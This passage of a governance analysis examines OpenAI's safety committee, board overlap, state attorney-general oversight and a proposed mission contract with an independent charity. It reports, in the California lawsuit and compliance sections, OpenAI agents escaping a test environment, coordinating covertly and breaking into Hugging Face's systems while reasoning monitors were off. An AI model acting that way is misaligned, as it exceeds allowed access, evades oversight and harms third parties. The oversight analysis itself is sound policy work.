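A resolution that the charity's board adopted on September 15, 2024 sets out the committee's full authority, but OpenAI has not published it either. Nor has OpenAI explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. Releasing a model surely does, but it is less clear whether the committee must also approve a risky internal test or a contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording, which would do the company little harm unless the wording reflects badly on it.

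### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. In the passage Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

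Kolter's testimony in court is useful because it shows that the committee doesn't approve everything the company sends it. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether either request came after the restructuring, when the company was due to sign the contract. Kolter also spoke of requests, although the memorandum lets the committee "require" a halt. He may just have chosen a politer word. The company agreed both times, so nobody knows what would happen if it refused.

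In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. This could be a third case, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision.

### Whether the committee has enough help

OpenAI has thousands of employees, while the committee's few members have other jobs. To question a safety test properly, they would need staff who can read the results and run their own tests. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

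Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found this alarming. Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking about oversight. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a charity whose committee can stop the company from releasing its products.

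*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, goes further and wrongly states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Paragraph 13 obliges the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, but it doesn't require the Foundation to ask. Since the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable, a shortage of staff would be mostly its own fault.

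Staff from the company would not fully solve the problem either. They would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they expected to return to, and many would own shares whose value depended on the next release. The committee would do better to hire some experts of its own and use the Support and Services Agreement to get them access to the models.

The committee also needs to know when something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs or had any say in the decision to continue testing.

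Under the memorandum, Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its board receives. If management misses a problem or doesn't report it to the board, the committee depends on employees willing to speak up. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is one side of a dispute, but the committee should want to know whether it is true, because apart from employees it has few ways to learn what happens inside the company.

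### Nine directors on both boards

For most of the year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. The memorandum required at least one more such director within a year. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also joined the committee, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board.

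Christiano is hard to dismiss as a friendly appointment. On the day of the announcement, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he has only one vote on the committee. When Fortune reported on the committee in 2025, the three members other than Kolter all sat on the company's board. If they have stayed and nobody else has joined, Kolter and Christiano are outnumbered three to two.

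Suppose the committee nevertheless tells the company to hold back a model, but the company's directors want to release it. If they release it, the company breaks the approval-right contract and the Foundation can sue. The Foundation's board would normally decide whether to sue, but most of its members would have just approved the release as directors of the company.

The company's directors might not need to break the contract, because six of the nine, acting as directors of the Foundation, could normally replace the committee's members or sign a weaker contract. Kolter and Christiano could vote against this but not block it. The memorandum bars the company's directors from chairing the committee and requires notice to the attorney general if the committee loses some of its authority, but it doesn't stop the Foundation's board from choosing a more agreeable chair.

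This also makes the protection in the Support and Services Agreement much weaker. The agreement cannot end without the Foundation's written consent, but most of the people who would give that consent also run the company that would ask for it. Even the memorandum with California was signed on the charity's behalf by a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies.

The directors owe the Foundation a duty to pursue its mission, and they would breach that duty if they weakened the committee to help the company make money. The attorneys general could then take them to court. So the contracts ultimately rely on a regulator, although a contract with an independent charity is supposed to work even when regulators are too busy or reluctant to act.

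### The case for sharing directors

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a direct defense of the overlap between the two boards, but its documents contain most of the arguments for one. *Built to benefit everyone* argues that because the company and the Foundation have the same mission, the mission and commercial success advance together. On this view, directors who sit on both boards don't have conflicting loyalties. On safety, the law supports this view better than critics sometimes admit, because both boards must consider only the mission.

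The need for expertise is another argument against a separate board. In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI emphasized the experience of its independent directors, who included a former head of the National Security Agency and a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation. Such people are hard to find, and they can supervise a company better if they regularly hear about its business. A separate board might know too little to use its power well, or might end up in a long fight with the company, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

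The letter also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as a charity that works through a for-profit subsidiary. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary, so there are no outside stockholders expecting a return. OpenAI's Foundation owns only about a quarter of the company, and on matters other than safety, the company's directors must also weigh the other owners' interests.

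Critics reply that a shared mission doesn't remove the conflict. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that even conscientious directors could always keep track of which role they are acting in. It argues that if directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control is "effectively meaningless", and the Foundation's power to appoint directors mostly protects them from large investors such as Microsoft. Other stockholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year by a two-thirds vote, so a director who often puts the mission first could lose their seat on the company's board. The memorandum addresses the conflict through annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which the company's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

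Many of the directors also have business interests at stake. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten who served before Christiano joined as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. Only Altman is an OpenAI employee, so the board can still describe most of its members as independent. A customer might want safer models, but it is hard to see why a charity with nearly $200 billion needs so many directors who do business with the company it supervises.

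The Foundation would have a conflict of interest even if all its directors were new. If a delay for safety reasons lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Its warrant pays out only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The legal duty to consider only the mission should keep directors from weighing these financial interests, but it is hard to prove that a director ignored that duty.

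OpenAI's most persuasive argument is the one about expertise, but it doesn't require the same people to vote on both boards. Kolter and Christiano already attend the company's board meetings without voting. The Foundation could give most of its other directors the same status and appoint different people to run the company. The people deciding whether to sue or refuse an amendment would then not be the ones who had approved the release in dispute.

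## OpenAI and the attorneys general: a mission supervised by regulators

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the main outside check on the OpenAI Foundation and the company, because the Foundation's board is unlikely to sue a company that most of its directors also help run. In October 2025 the two offices let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 commitments. California sued OpenAI a year later, after the company's models had hacked another business, but it sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to any company.

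### Where the attorneys general get their power

State attorneys general act for a charity's beneficiaries, who usually cannot sue for themselves. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

California relies on the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so it applies to OpenAI, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* cites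 a California decision to argue that the attorney general is "authorized and required" to make sure charities use their assets for the right purposes, though in practice the office chooses which cases to bring.

The attorneys general had a lot of influence over OpenAI's restructuring, even though it did not require a license from them, because they could threaten to challenge it in court. Few investors want to put billions of dollars into a company whose structure a judge might undo.

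### How they used it in 2025

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024, when OpenAI was planning to end the charity's control. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. Moelis's agreement with its own founder had led Delaware to change its corporate law that summer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a half. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, which Delaware credits to pressure from the two offices. This was probably the offices' biggest achievement, and they didn't have to file a lawsuit.

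The attorneys general continued to negotiate over the revised plan. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan "is subject to review", according to *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025). They also raised news reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides, which probably explains why an agreement about corporate structure includes a commitment to reduce risks to teenagers.

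California also bargained for its own economic interests. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists a commitment that "OpenAI will remain right here in California" alongside the concessions on safety and charitable assets. The memorandum begins with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment keeps both headquarters in the state. An attorney general answers to voters who, like OpenAI's investors, gain from the company's growth.

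### What the California memorandum fixes

Under paragraph 3, the company's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's existing mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization". That wording fixes the Foundation's mission on the day of the restructuring but does not clearly fix it afterward. If the Foundation adopted a new purpose in 2030, the company would arguably have to adopt it too. Delaware's summary of its own terms is a little firmer, because it refers to the Foundation's "current mission, which will remain in place after the recapitalization".

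This gap is smaller than it looks because under charity law the Foundation would still need a court's authorization to change its overall purpose. The greater risk is that its directors reinterpret that purpose without changing the wording, as OpenAI tried to do in 2024.

The Foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. While the Foundation holds these shares, the company needs its written approval to:

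- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
- merge, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors
- change its governance guidelines
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The Foundation loses all these rights if it gives up the shares, and paragraph 2 leaves that decision to its board. California's rights depend on the kind of change:

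| Change | Whose consent the memorandum requires | What California gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's mission | The Foundation's, while it holds Class N shares | 21 days' notice |
| A change of control of the company | The Foundation's, while it holds Class N shares | 21 days' notice |
| An amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares | The Foundation's, while it holds Class N shares | 21 days' notice |
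| Moving either headquarters out of California | Not specified | 21 days' notice |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's | Nothing specific, unless this counts as a change of control |
| The safety committee's authority | Not specified | Advance notice of material changes |
| The Foundation's own mission | Not specified | Nothing specific |
| Ending the memorandum | The Foundation's and the attorney general's | A veto |

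The 21 days begin only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can ask for more information and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. An attorney general who objects could therefore prepare a lawsuit during the notice period, and might be able to extend that period, but has no stated right to refuse. If the Foundation insisted on going ahead, the state would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

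Probably the most valuable commitment is in paragraph 8, which requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. OpenAI put this rule in the article of the company's certificate that states its mission, so the company needs the Foundation's approval to delete it. But the 21-day notice covers changes to "the PBC mission", and OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to give notice before deleting the safety rule because the mission would stay the same. The state could reply that paragraph 8 requires the certificate to contain the rule. The list of changes that need notice could easily have included it.

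The company also didn't sign the memorandum. California made its agreement with the Foundation on October 27, 2025, the day before OpenAI filed the company's certificate of incorporation. Several of the commitments describe what the company will do, such as publishing an annual report. If it doesn't, California's clearest claim under the memorandum is against the Foundation, for failing to make the company publish the report.

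### How Delaware's statement differs

Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same commitments. Going by the paragraph references in a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain, the statement leaves out only the terms that keep OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

The two documents have different legal forms, however. California's is an agreement in which the state promised not to object in return for commitments. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware declared that it would not object, on certain conditions. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both offices made their decisions depend on those conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

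This could matter if OpenAI broke a minor commitment, such as publishing an annual report. California could ask a judge to order the Foundation to keep its promise. Delaware may be able to do the same, but it would more naturally argue that OpenAI had failed to meet a condition, so the state was free to challenge the restructuring itself. A judge would be very reluctant to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on for years, especially over a missing report.

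The consent clause stops OpenAI from leaving the California agreement, but it also prevents a tougher attorney general from adding terms alone. In May 2026 the Economic Security Project published a call from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the restructuring, for Bonta to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI lists its shares. He could investigate or sue, but he would need the Foundation's agreement to rewrite the terms. A friendlier attorney general could release the Foundation from the memorandum altogether, and the text doesn't require court approval or a public hearing. One elected official would make that decision, whereas a private charity would at least need a board vote.

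### The British regulator that can refuse

In Britain, a regulator can veto a change to the purpose of one kind of company, while California's attorney general has to persuade a judge to block such a change. The British community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that exists to benefit the community and must keep its assets for that purpose. Parliament created CICs and their regulator in 2004. A CIC's members can vote to change its objects, the part of its constitution that sets its purpose, but the change has no effect unless the regulator approves it.

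The regulator can also appoint and remove directors and sue in the company's name. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's needed that last power but didn't have it.

The regulator's test is easy to pass, though, because a company only has to show that a reasonable person might consider its activities to benefit the community. A company that replaced "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" with "provide useful software to schools" would probably pass, while an American court applying *cy pres* would insist on something closer to the original purpose. The 2004 Act also requires the regulator to use its powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs.

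A leading AI company could hardly become a CIC, because CICs can pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends. But California could have copied the right of approval without the limit on dividends. Perhaps OpenAI refused, or perhaps Bonta did not want to be responsible for approving a company's decisions.

### What each office could do about a breach

Both offices can rely on their general powers over charities as well as the 2025 commitments. They can sue the Foundation's directors for breaching their duties, and ask a court to remove directors or recover misused assets. Unlike a charity claiming damages for a broken contract, they don't have to prove they lost money. Jennings warned soon after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

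Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that these powers reach the company indirectly. An attorney general could act if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is right in principle, but the state would have to prove why the committee's members voted as they did, and directors rarely put commercial motives in writing. The coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons when it made each important decision. This would take little effort and be very useful in court.

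The memorandum doesn't name any outsider who can enforce it, so OpenAI's users, employees and critics can only ask an attorney general to act. The Foundation's directors and the company's larger stockholders may have claims of their own, but they could not easily sue over an agreement between the state and the Foundation.

### California's lawsuit

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

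Bonta opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of testing models they knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and of misleading the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

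OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said the company had cooperated with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

Bonta had good reasons to use unfair competition and nuisance law, which let him sue the company directly without having to show what its directors were thinking. To prove a breach of paragraph 8, he would have to show that they had weighed something other than the mission.

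But any state can use its consumer protection law against any AI company. In August several states jointly demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama has no memorandum with OpenAI and doesn't supervise its Foundation. So OpenAI's unusual structure and the 2025 commitments have made less difference to enforcement than one might expect.

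The complaint also casts doubt on one of those commitments. Paragraph 18 entitles California to quarterly meetings with senior people at OpenAI and to "timely information about its operations". The state says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a year of regular meetings did not give Bonta's office the information it needed, and the subpoenas had produced little more of it by the time the state sued. A list of documents with deadlines would have been easier to enforce than "timely information".

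Any penalty the Foundation pays as a defendant would come from money set aside for the public, whose interests the attorney general is supposed to protect. It would make more sense for the company to pay.

Delaware doesn't appear to have gone to court over its conditions.

### Has OpenAI kept its commitments?

The most detailed account is the September 2026 review, which lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode wrote for Not For Private Gain. They gave each of the 20 commitments a status:

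| Status | Number | Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters, Class N control, the mission's wording, publishing the OpenAI Charter, the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Directors' duties and training, charitable assets, the Foundation's approval rights, the committee's contract and chair, meetings with the attorneys general, 21 days' notice |
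| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, support for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation, the annual report |

The lawyers found no clear breach, which is notable because they opposed the restructuring. But the largest group is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general can tell whether OpenAI has complied. For example, the public doesn't know when OpenAI meets with the attorneys general or what they discuss.

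The most serious doubt in the review is whether OpenAI considered only the mission before the Hugging Face attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved in the attack.

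This looks careless, but it may not breach paragraph 8. The paragraph restricts what directors and committee members can consider, but employees seem to have made these decisions. It also doesn't set a standard for how well directors must judge a risk, so a board that thought only about humanity and made a terrible mistake would have complied.

A similar doubt applies to independent directors. OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but it let the company's board decide who meets that standard. Several directors run businesses that are OpenAI customers. A court would probably hesitate to overrule the board unless its decision was clearly unreasonable.

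OpenAI has since appointed Paul Christiano as the second director who serves only the Foundation, meeting that deadline. It had not published an annual report by the time of the review, and none seems to have appeared since. The first was due around the end of October, but the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without setting a date, so OpenAI could say that it is not yet late. According to the review, the report should explain how the committee has used its powers and whether OpenAI still intends to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. That promise is in the OpenAI Charter but not in the company's certificate.

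*OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, is harsher. It gives OpenAI credit only for meeting the minimum requirements on nonprofit control, and accuses OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. According to ArcaMax, EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta that this triggered section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets procedures for approving self-dealing. The section may not apply, because it covers transactions to which the charity itself is a party, and the buyer here was presumably the company. The memorandum's requirement for "robust" conflict of interest policies is a better basis for a complaint, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot check whether the company followed it.

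### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum doesn't mention a listing, and California would be entitled to 21 days' notice only if the listing involved one of the changes in paragraph 19, such as an amendment that materially weakened the Class N shares. The Foundation could keep its powers after a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep them and that the safety committee's contract will remain in force.

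Even if those powers survive, new shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary vote, making it easier for other stockholders to remove a company director, which takes a two-thirds vote. Suppose that each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26% of them. Removing a director whom the Foundation supported would then take about 90% of the other stockholders' votes. If new shares cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% would be enough. That is still a large majority, and the Foundation could appoint a replacement with the same views.

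A listing would also help the attorneys general in some ways. OpenAI would have to tell investors about its governance and main legal risks, and might have to publish contracts it now keeps private. Investors and the federal securities regulator could sue over false statements in its filings. Anyone with $2 million of shares could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, as at Anthropic.

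The attorneys general would probably find it easier to get new commitments before the listing than afterwards. OpenAI would want to settle any dispute with them before selling shares to the public, and a judge would be even less willing to undo the structure after the sale.

### Regulators as guardians of a mission

An attorney general has advantages over a small charity. The office can demand documents before it sues, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI for funding. It can also combine charity law with other laws, as Bonta did in his claims. A charity with only a contract would have to gather its evidence after suing, and it couldn't sue over dangers the contract didn't cover.

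Money and staff are a bigger problem. Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026), but his office also handles matters ranging from housing to hospital mergers. Under the memorandum, the Foundation must pay for outside experts only when they review transactions that require 21 days' notice. California has to pay for experts to monitor ordinary safety decisions or investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where it most needs technical help.

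Elections make the supervision unpredictable. Voters in both states choose an attorney general every four years, most recently in November 2026. The winner may have promised to be tough on AI companies or may have other priorities. Supervision by two offices reduces this risk because OpenAI would have to satisfy both, but each office can also wait for the other to act.

Secrecy makes it hard for voters to judge how well either office is doing. The attorneys general may have prevented several bad decisions in private meetings, or they may have only listened to presentations. Publishing the dates and subjects of the meetings would reveal few trade secrets and would show whether the attorneys general are actually supervising the company.

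Charity supervision also applies only where a charity is involved. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity that controls the company, so no attorney general has commitments from Anthropic like those OpenAI made. An AI company that wanted to avoid this kind of oversight could start as a business. But if such a company made a contract with an independent charity, the charity's state attorney general would supervise the charity and could object if its directors sold the company a release from the contract for less than the release was worth to the public.

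## What a mission contract with an independent charity would have to say

A charity near Philadelphia once had a contract much like the one Alder AI's charity would need. The contract let the charity veto a company's plans to close hospitals. When the company announced a closure, the charity went to court a week later and won an injunction within another two weeks, but the hospital still closed.

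### The Crozer hospitals

In 2016 Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit company, bought the Crozer-Keystone hospitals from a nonprofit for $300 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge has blocked Crozer from closing Delaware County Memorial Hospital* (2022), most of the price went to pay off liabilities, and the Foundation for Delaware County, which represents the former owner's interests, received $55 million. Prospect promised not to close any of the hospitals before July 2026 without the consent of the foundation and a local advisory board. Both sides also agreed that any breach would cause "irreparable damage".

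In September 2022 Prospect announced that it would turn Delaware County Memorial Hospital into a psychiatric hospital with no emergency department. It later argued that it needed nobody's consent because this was a transition, not a closure. A judge blocked the plan 20 days after the announcement. But in November the state health department suspended the hospital's emergency services because its imaging services were inadequate, and in May 2023 an appeals court reversed the injunction. The foundation won in January 2025, when the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *CKHS, Inc. v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc* (2025). By then the hospital had been shut for more than two years, and Prospect had just filed for bankruptcy, as WHYY's *Too late* reported.

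The courts disagreed mainly about the evidence of harm. The foundation's only witness to harm was a public health director with 22 years of experience but no data on this hospital. The first appeals court found her testimony too speculative. The supreme court accepted it, because appeals courts must leave a trial judge's decision alone if there were reasonable grounds for it. The same rule would have protected a decision against the foundation, so a charity needs to win at the first hearing. The clause about irreparable damage helped but, as at Ben & Jerry's, it did not remove the need for evidence.

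A promise to delay an AI model is easier to enforce in one way, because Alder would only have to wait. To obey the injunction, Prospect had to keep staffing and equipping a hospital it wanted to close.

### An illustrative contract

Suppose Alder signs a contract with Harbor, an invented charity it does not control. Harbor has bought one Alder share because Delaware law expressly lets a company make this kind of promise to a stockholder. The terms below are only a plain-language illustration, and lawyers would need to add a lot of detail.

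| What Alder and Harbor agree | The failure it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Alder will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. If it can, Alder will wait until the laboratory confirms that agreed safeguards prevent this. | A judge cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise to "benefit humanity". |
| "Release" means giving anyone outside Alder access to the model, including in a trial with selected customers. | Prospect argued that a "transition" was not a closure. |
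| Alder will give Harbor 45 days' notice and the full test results. Harbor can question Alder's staff, and Alder will not punish them for answering. | OpenAI's safety committee depends largely on what the company tells it. |
| Harbor can sue in its own name. If it fails to act on a breach within ten days, a second charity can sue. | The Ben & Jerry's directors had no right to sue over the mission. Dogwood had the right to sue HCA but did not use it. |
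| A court can order Alder to wait. Alder will also pay Harbor a stated sum, as part of the original bargain, whenever it gives notice late. | A charity can rarely prove that it lost money. |
| Alder will not transfer its models or training code to anyone who has not signed the same contract with Harbor. | A buyer of assets generally does not take on the seller's promises. |
| Alder will pay Harbor $100 million at signing and cannot reclaim it. | Unilever withheld the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's money during a dispute. |
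| The laboratories will update the test every year. If two of them identify a new danger, Harbor can delay a release for up to 60 days while they examine it. | The Gates Foundation had probably bargained only for the vaccines it was funding. |

The first term is an if-then commitment, a promise to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea with the same weapons example. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, had privately encouraged companies to adopt such commitments voluntarily, but a company can rewrite a voluntary policy on its own. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, also recommends promises that a court can check. It warns against accepting only a right to be consulted, because the board can listen and then release the model anyway.

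Harbor should choose the laboratory from an agreed list, and Alder should pay the bill. If Alder chose, the laboratory would have a reason to please Alder to get the next contract.

The notice period is based on the Crozer case, in which the foundation needed 20 days to get its injunction. Harbor would also need time to read technical results and prepare its evidence.

The $100 million should last. If Harbor spends 4% of it annually, it has $4 million a year for a small technical staff, and it can draw on the capital to pay for a lawsuit as expensive as the one in Kansas City. Harbor should not invest any of the money in Alder, so that it doesn't lose money by delaying a release.

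Suppose Alder gives notice on May 1 that it will release a model on June 15. On May 10 the laboratory reports that the model gives a novice usable instructions for making a toxin. Alder's directors think the laboratory is being too cautious and decide to go ahead. Harbor takes the report to court. The judge has to decide only whether the laboratory has confirmed the safeguards, not whether the model would be good for humanity.

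The stated payment alone would not stop Alder. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* raises the possibility that fiduciary duties could require directors to break such a contract when doing so is more profitable. Harbor therefore needs the court order for the release itself and should use the payments for smaller failures, such as late notice.

### Offering the charity money for a release

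The contract protects the mission only as long as Harbor refuses to end or change it, because the two sides can agree to end the contract, and even to delete a clause that forbids amendments.

Suppose a company buys Alder and offers Harbor $500 million to give up the testing requirement. Harbor's directors owe it duties of loyalty and care, but these do not require them to refuse. If Harbor's purpose is to reduce the risks from AI, they might honestly conclude that $500 million of research would achieve more than testing one company's models, and a court would probably accept that. Turning the offer down without considering it might even breach their duty of care. They would have to seek a fair price, because the contract is Harbor's property. They also could not take jobs or money for themselves as part of the deal.

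Investors can make such an offer very hard to refuse. According to Chan Loui, OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025 on terms that could force it to return $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of the year. An investor could make its money conditional on Harbor releasing the company. Harbor's directors would then have to consider whether refusing would ruin the company.

An American charity doesn't usually need anyone's approval to change an ordinary contract. But before selling all or substantially all of its assets, a California charity must notify the attorney general, and a New York charity must get approval from the attorney general or a court. A charity also needs a court's approval to change the purpose of assets it holds in trust.

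Because Harbor would keep its $100 million endowment after releasing Alder, its directors could say that they had disposed of only a small part of its assets. To avoid this, Harbor's founders could put the contract in a separate charitable trust that owns little else.

An attorney general can still sue when no approval rule applies. In 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey moved to diversify its investments by selling the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block the sale, as Variant recounts.

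### How a company could capture the charity

If Alder's friends ran Harbor, they could release Alder from the contract for free. Prospect appointed four of the nine members of the Crozer advisory board and could reject another four on reasonable grounds, so it had some say over eight seats. The foundation was much better protected because its consent was required separately.

Weiss argues that companies and their investors can influence outside guardians by controlling the money, computing power and knowledge they need. This can work as well as appointing the guardians. Even guardians who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

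The Crozer foundation came under this kind of pressure during Prospect's bankruptcy, when a judge pressed it to provide $13 million to keep two hospitals open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Emergency court hearing held on struggles to keep Crozer’s Delaware County hospitals* (2025). When the foundation agreed to contribute, one of its board members sued to stop its money from going to Prospect. A judge granted the request, but five hours later the board member and the foundation jointly ended the case, as reported in WHYY's *Short-term agreement reached to keep Crozer Health open*. A state senator told CBS News that the state, the county and the foundation had spent $40 million on keeping the hospitals open, but the hospitals closed.

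Harbor could guard against capture by having several outside bodies, such as universities and a professional society of engineers, each appoint some of its directors for a single six-year term. It could also buy its own computing power and bar directors and staff from working for Alder or its main investors for three years after they leave. That bar would make recruiting harder, because many of the people who understand AI models best will want to work for an AI company at some point.

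Harbor's founders could also make a release harder to get:

| Safeguard | What a release would take | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second charity with a veto | The consent of two boards | The same donors might influence both. |
| A duty to notify the state | Notice to the attorney general, say 60 days in advance | The office might be too busy to respond. |
| A purpose that forbids Harbor to release Alder for money | A court's permission to change the purpose | Somebody has to object if Harbor ignores it. |

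Restricting Harbor's purpose seems the best of these, provided Harbor also has to notify the state. The restriction would give the attorney general clear grounds to sue, and the notice would give them time to do it. The purpose has to be specific, such as "to enforce testing agreements with AI developers, and never to give one up for payment". If the purpose were only to make AI safer, the directors could describe almost any deal as a new way of pursuing it, much as OpenAI did in 2024.

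A second charity would help most against a secret deal, especially if different people fund it and appoint its directors. But it would also make a bad term harder to correct, since either board could block the change.

### What bankruptcy does to the contract

When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop automatically. The company can then ask the judge to let it reject contracts it finds burdensome. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other party can claim damages, but it usually has to share what is left with other unsecured creditors and may get only a few cents on the dollar. Harbor would have great difficulty calculating its loss, so its claim might be worth very little. It could argue that it was still entitled to an injunction against a release because money could not make up for the harm, but courts have disagreed about when such rights survive bankruptcy.

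Alder could also sell its models during the bankruptcy without binding the buyer to its promise. In 2015, California's attorney general approved the restructuring of a nonprofit hospital chain, later called Verity, on the condition that its hospitals keep providing emergency care and other services. The conditions were written to cover "any and all current and future owners". Verity went bankrupt in 2018, and a judge of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California let Santa Clara County buy two of the hospitals free of those conditions (*In re Verity Health System of California*, 2018). A higher court refused to stop the $235 million sale, according to *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale* in Becker's Hospital Review.

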